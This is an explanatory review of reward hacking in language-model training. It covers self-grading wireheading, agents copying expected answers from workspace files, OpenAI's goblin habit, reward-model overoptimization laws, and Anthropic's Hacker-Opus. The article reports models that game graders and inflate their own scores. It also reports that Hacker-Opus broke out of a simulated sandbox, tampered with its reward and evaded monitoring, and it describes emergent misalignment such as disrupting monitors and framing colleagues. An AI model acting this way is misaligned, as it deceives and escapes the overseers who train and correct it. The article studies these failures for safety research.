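The average almost doubled, but web browsing accounted for over 60% of the gain. PAE's tasks were also worse, so its judge doesn't fully explain its poor result. In a second comparison, both methods trained a model to imitate every attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model, so neither needed a grader. PAE then reached 30.1% and Self-Challenging 32.2%, a gap of 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 points when grading was used. This suggests that reliable grading mattered, although vague tasks may also do less harm when a strong model demonstrates them.

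Training with methods that keep collecting new attempts raised the calculation score further, to 43.2%. However, GRPO was unstable, and its score suddenly dropped to zero without careful tuning.

### RLAnything: training the grader alongside the agent

Both methods leave the verifier unchanged once training begins. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model together with the policy and rewrites tasks as the two improve. The paper tests this on computer tasks, household chores in a text game, and coding. For the computer tasks, the policy and the reward model began as copies of the same model.

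A program first determines whether an attempt succeeded, which gives an outcome of 1 or −1. The reward model then judges each step three times, giving 1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The policy's reward for a step is

step reward = outcome + average of the three verdicts

If an attempt fails but two of the three verdicts on a step are favourable, the step receives a reward of −1 + 1/3, or −0.67. In a successful attempt, the same verdicts would give it 1.33. Favourable verdicts can reduce the penalty for a failed attempt but can't make the reward positive.

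The step reward is also used to train the reward model. Each verdict's reward is the step reward multiplied by the verdict, so in the failed attempt the two favourable verdicts receive −0.67 each and the unfavourable one receives +0.67. The outcome therefore decides which verdicts training reinforces, which ties the system to real results. Kimi K2's critic similarly kept training on tasks that a program could check. However, an accurate verdict on a good step counts as a mistake if the agent later fails for another reason.

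Wang and colleagues also tried giving the verdicts four times as much weight in training the reward model, so that they could outweigh the outcome. On household chores, the reward model's accuracy in judging individual steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but its accuracy in predicting outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%.

The reward model's judgments are also used to revise the tasks. When the policy passes a task more than 80% or less than 20% of the time, another language model reads a summary of the steps marked as errors and rewrites the task. In one spreadsheet task, every attempt to build a pivot table failed. The new version listed the menu items to use, and one attempt in eight succeeded. A harder version is accepted only if the policy still passes it more than 20% of the time, which removes most impossible tasks. A stronger model solved 94–97% of the accepted tasks at least once in 16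 attempts.

Tasks of moderate difficulty also help the reward model. If nearly every attempt fails, the reward model gets few examples of successful work and can do well by marking everything as bad.

The researchers added one changing part at a time:

| Parts that change in training | Computer tasks | Household chores | Coding (LiveBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
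| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% | 43.2% |

Training the policy alone, with a fixed reward model, produced more than half of the gain in each column. Training the reward model as well added only 1.3 points on computer tasks, about three of the 230 tasks, but helped more with household chores. On kinds of computer task absent from training, the whole system raised the score from 16.1% to 21.3%, and 3.7 of those 5.2 points came from training the policy alone.

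In coding, the reward model writes unit tests instead of judging steps. It earns credit for tests that catch wrong programs only if those tests also pass every program known to be correct. The share of correct tests on LiveBench rose from 27.8% to 78.9%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy only on the finished reward model's verdicts, and it did better than a policy trained only on outcomes. This could save people from writing a checking script for every computer task, although the reward model had already learned from such scripts, so the result doesn't show that the system can work without them. Task automation is also limited. A computer task with a new goal needs a new verifier, and the team prepared variants of 47 tasks in advance.

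### When the model's own grade is the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) removed the outside check. Wireheading means getting reward by manipulating the measurement instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run used one of three rewards:

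- Control: an outside score is the reward, and the model gives no grade.
- Honest: the model also grades its answer, but the reward is still the outside score.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade, between 0 and 1, is the reward.

A model that always gives itself a perfect score earns 1 each time, which is 1 − r more than the average of r it would earn by grading honestly. Africa and Ting prove that this advantage persists over any number of steps. The proof doesn't imply that the answers must get worse, because any answer graded 1 earns the same reward, whether it is good or nonsense.

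In summarisation, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed at about 0.05. With the control reward, the outside score was about 0.20. The gap between grade and outside score was 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap was still 0.55 for summaries but was around zero or negative for the other tasks.

These gaps don't establish Africa and Ting's conclusion that wireheading is worst on ambiguous tasks. A model that always gives itself 1 has a gap of 0.20 on a task it gets right 80% of the time and 0.95 on one where it scores 0.05, even though it grades itself the same way on both. Summaries are also scored by word overlap with a reference summary, so even a good one may score low, and part of the 0.55 gap may reflect a harsh measure rather than overconfidence. The comparison between the two self-grading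 conditions is sounder because they differ only in the source of the reward. By that comparison, using the model's own grade as the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap.

Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may pursue the task and the inflated grade as separate sources of reward. But Mistral received no extra reward for correct sums in this condition, so it may have just kept a skill it already had.

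In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether Llama's arithmetic accuracy, which rose slightly at the end of the 500 rounds, would have recovered with longer training. An author replied that the rise was within the margin of error. Once every grade is close to 1, the grades do little to change the model. The reader also doubted that the result would hold for much larger models, which the paper lists as a limitation. Another objection was that self-graded summaries might drift towards the model's own taste instead of people's, even if the grades were sincere.

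Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation here. Africa and Ting warn that the separation may not be enough for a model that can detect that its grades affect decisions about its deployment.

### Loops that rewrite instructions

A system can optimize for a faulty score without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that rewrote the instructions of agents and judges and kept the versions that scored best. Most of the agents reviewed contracts and compliance documents. The loops never changed a model's weights, but they selected for high scores much as training does.

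The agents scored 47 out of 47 on contract-analysis tasks, but they had copied the expected answers from files that earlier runs left in the workspace. In a clean sandbox without tools, agents given the same instructions scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%), though losing the tools may explain some of the drop. The agents certainly cheated, because they gave the expected answer to a faulty task that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible tasks, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

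In another loop, the agent's rewritten instructions were to fill its explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

A separate loop tuned a judge that rated code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. In an early version, one rewrite of the judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't parse the judge's output and filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's actual scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken instructions.

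The tuned judge exactly matched senior engineers' ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but it matched only 51.9% of the ratings on the full set of 54. Engineers rated only those 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings rated the other 39, so the lower figure only partly measures agreement with people. If the judge still matched 12 of the 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting to the small tuning set and errors in the model's ratings could both have contributed to the drop.

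Four attempts to improve the rubric's wording did not help. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories, with each version run once.

### Shared errors and self-preference

Even a self-grade that isn't deliberately inflated can be wrong, because the mistakes in an answer and in its grade may have the same cause. Suppose a model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Its repair of the leap-day bug will accept 29 February 1900, and a copy of the model will probably approve the repair. Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. If three graders each accept a wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority accepts it only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when their errors are identical.

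*RLAnything* contains a hint of this effect. In the household chores, the policy and reward model both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Another Qwen model, used as the reference, agreed with 47.0% of the untrained reward model's verdicts on individual steps, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed with 40.5%. After training, agreement rose to 56.4% and 52.2%, respectively. The reward model therefore improved by either measure, but it looks less accurate when the reference is unrelated. Shared errors could explain the gap, but so could a difference in quality between the two references.

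A grader may also favour its own work. In tests on code, a model rated a correct program above an incorrect one 99% of the time when it hadn't written the programs and 89% of the time when it had. For its own programs, its ratings of incorrect ones rose more than its ratings of correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. A developer who tested the grader only on a fixed collection of programs it hadn't written would have missed this.

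The bias was weak for most pairs of different models, so using another model as the grader should help, but it doesn't remove errors that many models share. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the same empty answers fooled judges from several companies. Two models that grade each other could also both learn to inflate their grades. The author who replied in the discussion of self-grading expected this on sufficiently hard tasks but hadn't tested it.

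Giving the grader a separate role is not enough either. In a later version of Wahi's loops, one model proposed changes to the instructions and another from the same family had to approve them. In about fifty rounds, the second model approved six changes that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught all six by rerunning the tasks.

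## OpenAI's goblins: how one reward signal changed several models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers compared a faulty grader's scores with a more trustworthy measure, so they could see when a model began to exploit the grader. A developer may have no such measure for style. OpenAI had this problem when a reward for playful writing taught ChatGPT to mention goblins. The habit grew over several model versions, without a collapse in any test score or a jump in any training metric, before the company found the cause.

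### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which changes the style of its answers. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains that the company trained its models for this personality with a dedicated reward, which turned out to give especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

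| Date | Model | Mentions of creatures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | "goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | a larger rise, then a fall when OpenAI retired Nerdy |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | higher than in GPT-5.4, although this model never had Nerdy |

The habit probably began earlier. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes a few phrases they saw, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

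After GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI counted mentions of "goblin" by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This percentage doesn't measure how often the words appeared or how much higher those outputs scored.

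A small bonus could have been enough. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used, but under GRPO a slightly higher score can give a response as much advantage as being the only success in its group, as with partial credit in Agent World Model.

OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of grader produced the reward. Its post uses the term "reward signal" and doesn't mention a reward model, an LLM judge or human raters. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't support this. An automated grader seems more likely because reinforcement learning requires scoring a huge number of rollouts, though people may have supplied the preferences the grader was based on.

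OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" can be charming. The habit becomes annoying when it is repeated across many conversations, so any grader that scores one answer at a time would have had trouble detecting the problem.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, it tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, both with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt, for example, they would have risen from 0.02% to about 0.1% without it. The habit could therefore spread to every kind of conversation while most mentions still came from answers given with the Nerdy prompt.

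OpenAI infers that training for Nerdy caused the wider habit. The parallel rise supports this, but the post doesn't describe a comparison run without the reward, which would have shown how many goblin mentions had other causes.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on the same question. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". Each copy of a model learned under one of 15 system prompts. They then computed

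narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit that appears only under its training prompt can score up to 100 percentage points, while one that is equally common under all prompts scores 0. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly did not spread when the model was trained with some other prompts. The team repeated the test with three more habits: shorter reasoning, agreement with users' wrong solutions, and code that passes only the visible tests, bringing the total to 120 trained models.

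How far the trained behaviour spread to other prompts depended partly on how close the training prompt was to the model's default persona, the character it adopts without a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this distance before training by comparing the model's average internal activations with and without the prompt on 10,000 web texts. Behaviour trained under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Their explanation is that the default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes the persona also changes behaviour under other prompts.

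To test whether closeness to the default causes wider spread, the researchers first trained a model to respond to web text under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. This lowered the narrowness of later goblin training under the playful prompt from 61.9 to 51.3. For reward hacking, narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1, so the cheating became as common under other prompts as under the one used in training. Both results suggest that closeness does widen the spread, though only modestly for goblins.

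The numbers don't apply to OpenAI's models, which learned from rewards rather than by imitation, as these models did. But the result suggests that a personality prompt does little to confine what a model learns under it if the model behaves much the same with or without the prompt.

A training prompt may be better at keeping a habit from spreading if it names the habit. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes experiments in which adding the prompt "You are a malicious evil assistant" during training on bad behaviour made that behaviour spread less. The quoted parts of the Nerdy prompt call for playful language and don't mention creatures.

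### From one model's answers to the next model's data

The habit also spread through training data. Developers use some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that contained goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. Reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the model's rollouts.
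4. Developers turn some of those rollouts into examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns to imitate the examples mentions goblins more readily, so later rollouts contain still more of them.

OpenAI gives no growth rate for this loop, but a hypothetical example shows how fast it could run. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and developers are twice as likely to select those answers for training as other answers because they score well. Goblins then appear in 3.9% of the training examples. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, and developers keep selecting answers the same way, the share reaches 14% after three rounds and 40% after five.

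If mentioning goblins had no effect on which outputs were selected, the share of outputs mentioning them would stay at 2%. Reusing outputs as training data therefore only preserves the habit, and the biased reward makes it grow. Removing the reward doesn't remove the habit as long as the old outputs remain in the data.

This may be why GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 without ever having the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. The post doesn't separate the two effects.

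### What the remedies left in place

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Retiring the prompt stopped users from choosing the source of most of the goblins but didn't retrain the model. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

That was too late for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, it drew something closer to a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo. It suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the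 instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

Filtering by word catches only the words on the list, and it can remove good examples. OpenAI found, for example, that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Removing the reward is more thorough, but the post has no measurements from a model trained entirely after that change.

Zhao and colleagues propose preventing the spread during training by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour under a chosen reference persona close to what it was before. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

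### Searching for a habit without a name

OpenAI first measured the goblins by luck. In November, after users complained that the model was too familiar, the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. The result didn't look alarming, and OpenAI connected the goblins to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, about four months later.

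The investigators quickly found the faulty reward once they knew which words to look for, because a program can easily sort outputs by whether they contain "goblin". Many habits cannot be found by searching for a word. If a model had learned to agree with users too readily or to leave out awkward results, each answer might look reasonable. Such a habit could go unnoticed for longer, and the delay would matter more if the habit were cheating, which spread to harmful acts in Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment.

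The case can't show how common such habits are. OpenAI investigated the goblins because they were odd enough for people to notice. Estimating how common hidden habits are would require auditing a sample of rewards chosen without regard to complaints.

Chance may also partly determine which habit a model develops. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts, using the model's own rating of each answer as the reward. The runs ended in different personas and turns of phrase, so a list of habits from one training run may be of little use for the next.

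### How true quality rises and then falls

The goblins are one symptom of a more general problem. A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers becomes less accurate as training pushes the policy towards whatever the grader scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, optimised a policy against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

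They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty holds down. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The logarithm is natural.

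For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives the turning point:

d at the peak = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold score there is β times that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
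| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

Past the peak, further training makes the answers worse, and at a distance of d = 7.39 the whole gain is gone. The proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite there.

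Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came later. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise can't fully explain the decline, because if the proxy's score were the true score plus ordinary random error, optimisation would be less efficient but the answers would still improve.

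Periodically retraining the proxy on fresh preferences should reduce the damage. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, k rounds raise the final score by βd log k compared with one round. In the example, a policy at distance 4 would score 4.0 after four rounds instead of 1.23 after one. The goblin loop also ran over several rounds, but it carried the old outputs forward without correcting the reward's bias.

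*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the second formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

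Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. This agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gain grows roughly as the square root of K. It also implies that optimisation stops paying off once K reaches about log M. More data raises that limit very slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

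Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The rule explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak score, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They didn't use human preferences, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in actual reinforcement learning.

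Neither law would have predicted the goblins, because both describe average quality over many prompts, which can keep rising while a single bad habit spreads.

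## Anthropic's Hacker-Opus: what training on exploitable tasks taught a model

OpenAI's goblins did little harm when they spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT, but a habit of cheating could do much more. To study how far such a habit spreads, Anthropic deliberately trained a model, which it named Hacker-Opus, on tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. It published the experiment in August 2026.

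### Eighty exploitable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes giving a model of the same class as Claude Opus further reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's real training environments, all with known flaws. Monitoring had caught a model cheating in some of them during an earlier training run, and reviewers had found the weaknesses in others during quality checks. Anthropic wanted to see what a model would become if the company didn't screen its environments.

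The researchers then tested Hacker-Opus in simulations where another language model produced every tool's responses, so its actions had no real effects. Some scenarios drew on real events, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the researchers think this kind of training may help explain. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed-off system it was supposed to stay in, and attacked other simulated systems, including some that belonged to outside organisations. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around monitoring.

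Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved as much as Hacker-Opus. The comparison with the earlier version shows that the extra training changed the model, but not that the flaws were responsible, since the earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning overall. The public models provide some evidence that the flaws mattered, because they also went through reinforcement learning, but on environments that Anthropic had tried to screen.

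### With and without a visible grader

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus did no worse than the regular Opus on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it to "go rogue". But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

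The researchers conclude that Hacker-Opus seeks reward within the episode, meaning a high score on its current attempt, and otherwise appears aligned. The main evidence is that its misbehaviour depended on the grader. Its reasoning while misbehaving also mentioned satisfying the grader or scoring well. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or secure rewards in later episodes.

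That last point matters for safety because a model that pursued a goal beyond the current attempt might behave well in training to avoid being changed, in which case its good scores would not help predict its later behaviour. A model that pursues only a high score on the current task has no such reason to delay bad behaviour.

Hacker-Opus's good behaviour without a grader is harder to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model which does whatever it thinks a grader rewards may also score highly on alignment tests, because it can guess that the testers want good behaviour. Hacker-Opus's refusals could therefore come from values that the training left intact, or from a correct guess about what the test was for. The Anthropic researchers say that ordinary alignment tests give little hint of what is wrong with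 this model.

### An earlier experiment and its replication

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported a much broader effect. They gave models information about ways to cheat, in prompts or in documents written for the purpose, and the models learned to use them on coding tasks in the company's production environments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that this drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Researchers call this spread from one bad habit to generally bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

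Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and its training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom built a version from open models and tools at the UK AI Security Institute, and reported it in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. They left three known shortcuts open in the tests and removed the easy problems, so that honest attempts would rarely succeed.

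In one setup, the prompt described the shortcuts and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the shortcuts, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, while the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The cheating was consistent, but the misalignment that followed was not. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat:

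| Test | Olmo 7B, run 1 | Olmo 7B, run 2 | Olmo 32B, run 1 | Olmo 32B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Framing a colleague | 65.0% | 39.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the increase came from one test, on which two runs of the same model could differ by 26 percentage points. The control was better than the one for Hacker-Opus, because Golechha and colleagues gave other copies the same training with the shortcuts disabled. Compared with these copies, the larger Olmo model had clearly become more misaligned. The result for the smaller one is less certain, since its control had also become more misaligned. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues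 hadn't seen.

These rates come from an LLM judge. The original judges had counted gibberish, confusion and evasive answers from small open models as signs of bad intent, so the team replaced them with Claude Opus 4.6 and a strict rubric. It also dropped two of the six original tests.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak spread, including the size of their models and the small number of shortcuts. A model can memorise three shortcuts, but when there are many different ones, the simplest thing to learn may be a general tendency to seek reward. The researchers expected such a tendency to bring more misalignment. The results for Hacker-Opus, which was trained in 80 environments, only partly match this account. It pursued scores in unfamiliar situations, but outside graded tasks it seemed no worse than before.

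Astral Codex Ten offers a tentative explanation based on earlier research by Owain Evans and colleagues. A model they trained to write insecure code became malicious in general, but the effect didn't appear when the user wanted the code for a cybersecurity class. Hacker-Opus may similarly treat cheating as part of passing its training, and so draw no wider conclusion about its own character. If so, the models in the 2025 experiment must have interpreted their cheating differently, which the explanation doesn't account for.

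### o3 and the grader's preferences

Anthropic selected Hacker-Opus's training environments for their flaws, so results from the model can't show whether ordinary training also makes models pursue the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. These versions had been trained only for capability, not safety.

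A model that follows its developer and one that follows its grader behave identically as long as both want the same thing. The method therefore sets the two against each other:

1. Generate two sets of documents. One describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other reverses the two.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

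The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt, where a capable model might have recognised it as a test. The model also probably wouldn't have believed some of the odder claims in a prompt, such as an order from OpenAI's leadership to use a particular kind of loop.

In one task, the agent has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

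| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a task-focused grader didn't make it more dishonest. Documents saying that the grader valued honesty did change its behaviour, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

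Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding tests involving harmless preferences, such as the type of quotation mark. As training progressed, the model sided more often with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

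Training on cheating also had a large effect. An unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a copy that other researchers had trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

The o3 result partly answers the objection about selection, because nobody deliberately built that training run from faulty environments. Some of its environments may still have been faulty, and breaking a promise in a test is much milder than what Hacker-Opus did. The finding also doesn't apply directly to the released o3, which had safety training. Such training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders reward good behaviour in the situations the training covers.

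### What carries over to AI-made tasks

Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus only on exploitable environments, so its share of faulty tasks was far higher than in normal training. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over a tenth of them, and some of those were merely broken or misconfigured. The experiment compares Hacker-Opus with a model trained without the exploitable environments, so it provides little evidence about training on a mixture in which most tasks are sound.

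A small share of exploitable tasks can supply many of the rewards. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are exploitable and the agent cheats successfully on 90% of its attempts at them, while it solves 30% of the others honestly. Cheating then accounts for a quarter of the rewarded attempts (9 of every 36). GRPO gives each successful cheat less weight once the agent cheats on nearly every attempt in a group, but by then the habit is well established.

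Anthropic also reports no separate results for environments with AI-written graders, so the experiment can't show whether training on them leads to more cheating than training on environments with human-written graders.

The mechanism doesn't depend on who wrote the grader, since the training algorithm receives only the score. Generated tasks are often impossible, and *VerifierBench* found that generated verifiers accept many wrong attempts. Anthropic names both defects, environments that allow cheating and environments that nobody can solve without it, as disproportionately large causes of misaligned behaviour. If a task is impossible and its grader still accepts some attempts, every rewarded attempt is a false positive.

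But not every false positive teaches an agent to exploit its grader. An agent might forget to test for 29 February in a century year and pass because the verifier doesn't test for it either. Training then reinforces careless work, without giving the agent any reason to think about the grader. Hacker-Opus, by contrast, was trained on attempts from environments known to be exploitable. If most of a generated verifier's errors reward honest mistakes, counting them all overstates the danger of this kind of misalignment.

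The type of grader may matter too. Astral Codex Ten cites a comment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who distinguishes automated graders, which an agent can hack, from rubric-based graders, which it can only flatter or game. On the blog's reading, models treat people more like rubric-based graders, so they misbehave towards people in subtler ways. On that view, a model trained against flawed verifiers could learn to break into systems, while one trained against a flawed LLM judge would be more likely to learn to tell people what they want to hear. The Hacker-Opus results don't test this distinction.

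### Testing environments and reading transcripts

The most direct remedy is to find exploits before a model learns them in training. Anthropic reports that this became difficult. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic fixed the environments and restarted from a version of the model saved before these habits appeared.

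By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed them all, but a person had to decide on each one it flagged. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. Every repaired environment had to pass the new review before returning to training. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments never triggered a warning.

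AI-made tasks would put more strain on this kind of review, because a pipeline like Agent World Model can generate thousands of tasks without adding anyone to judge the flags. It would help to prove that each task is possible, as DeepSeek does with a working solution. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that their cybersecurity challenges can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way.

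Reading transcripts can catch exploits that the review missed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. An LLM judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally. LLM judges have a worse record as a source of reward. Spotting a rewritten test file is easier than deciding whether a repair is correct, and in this comparison no model was being trained to get past the judge.

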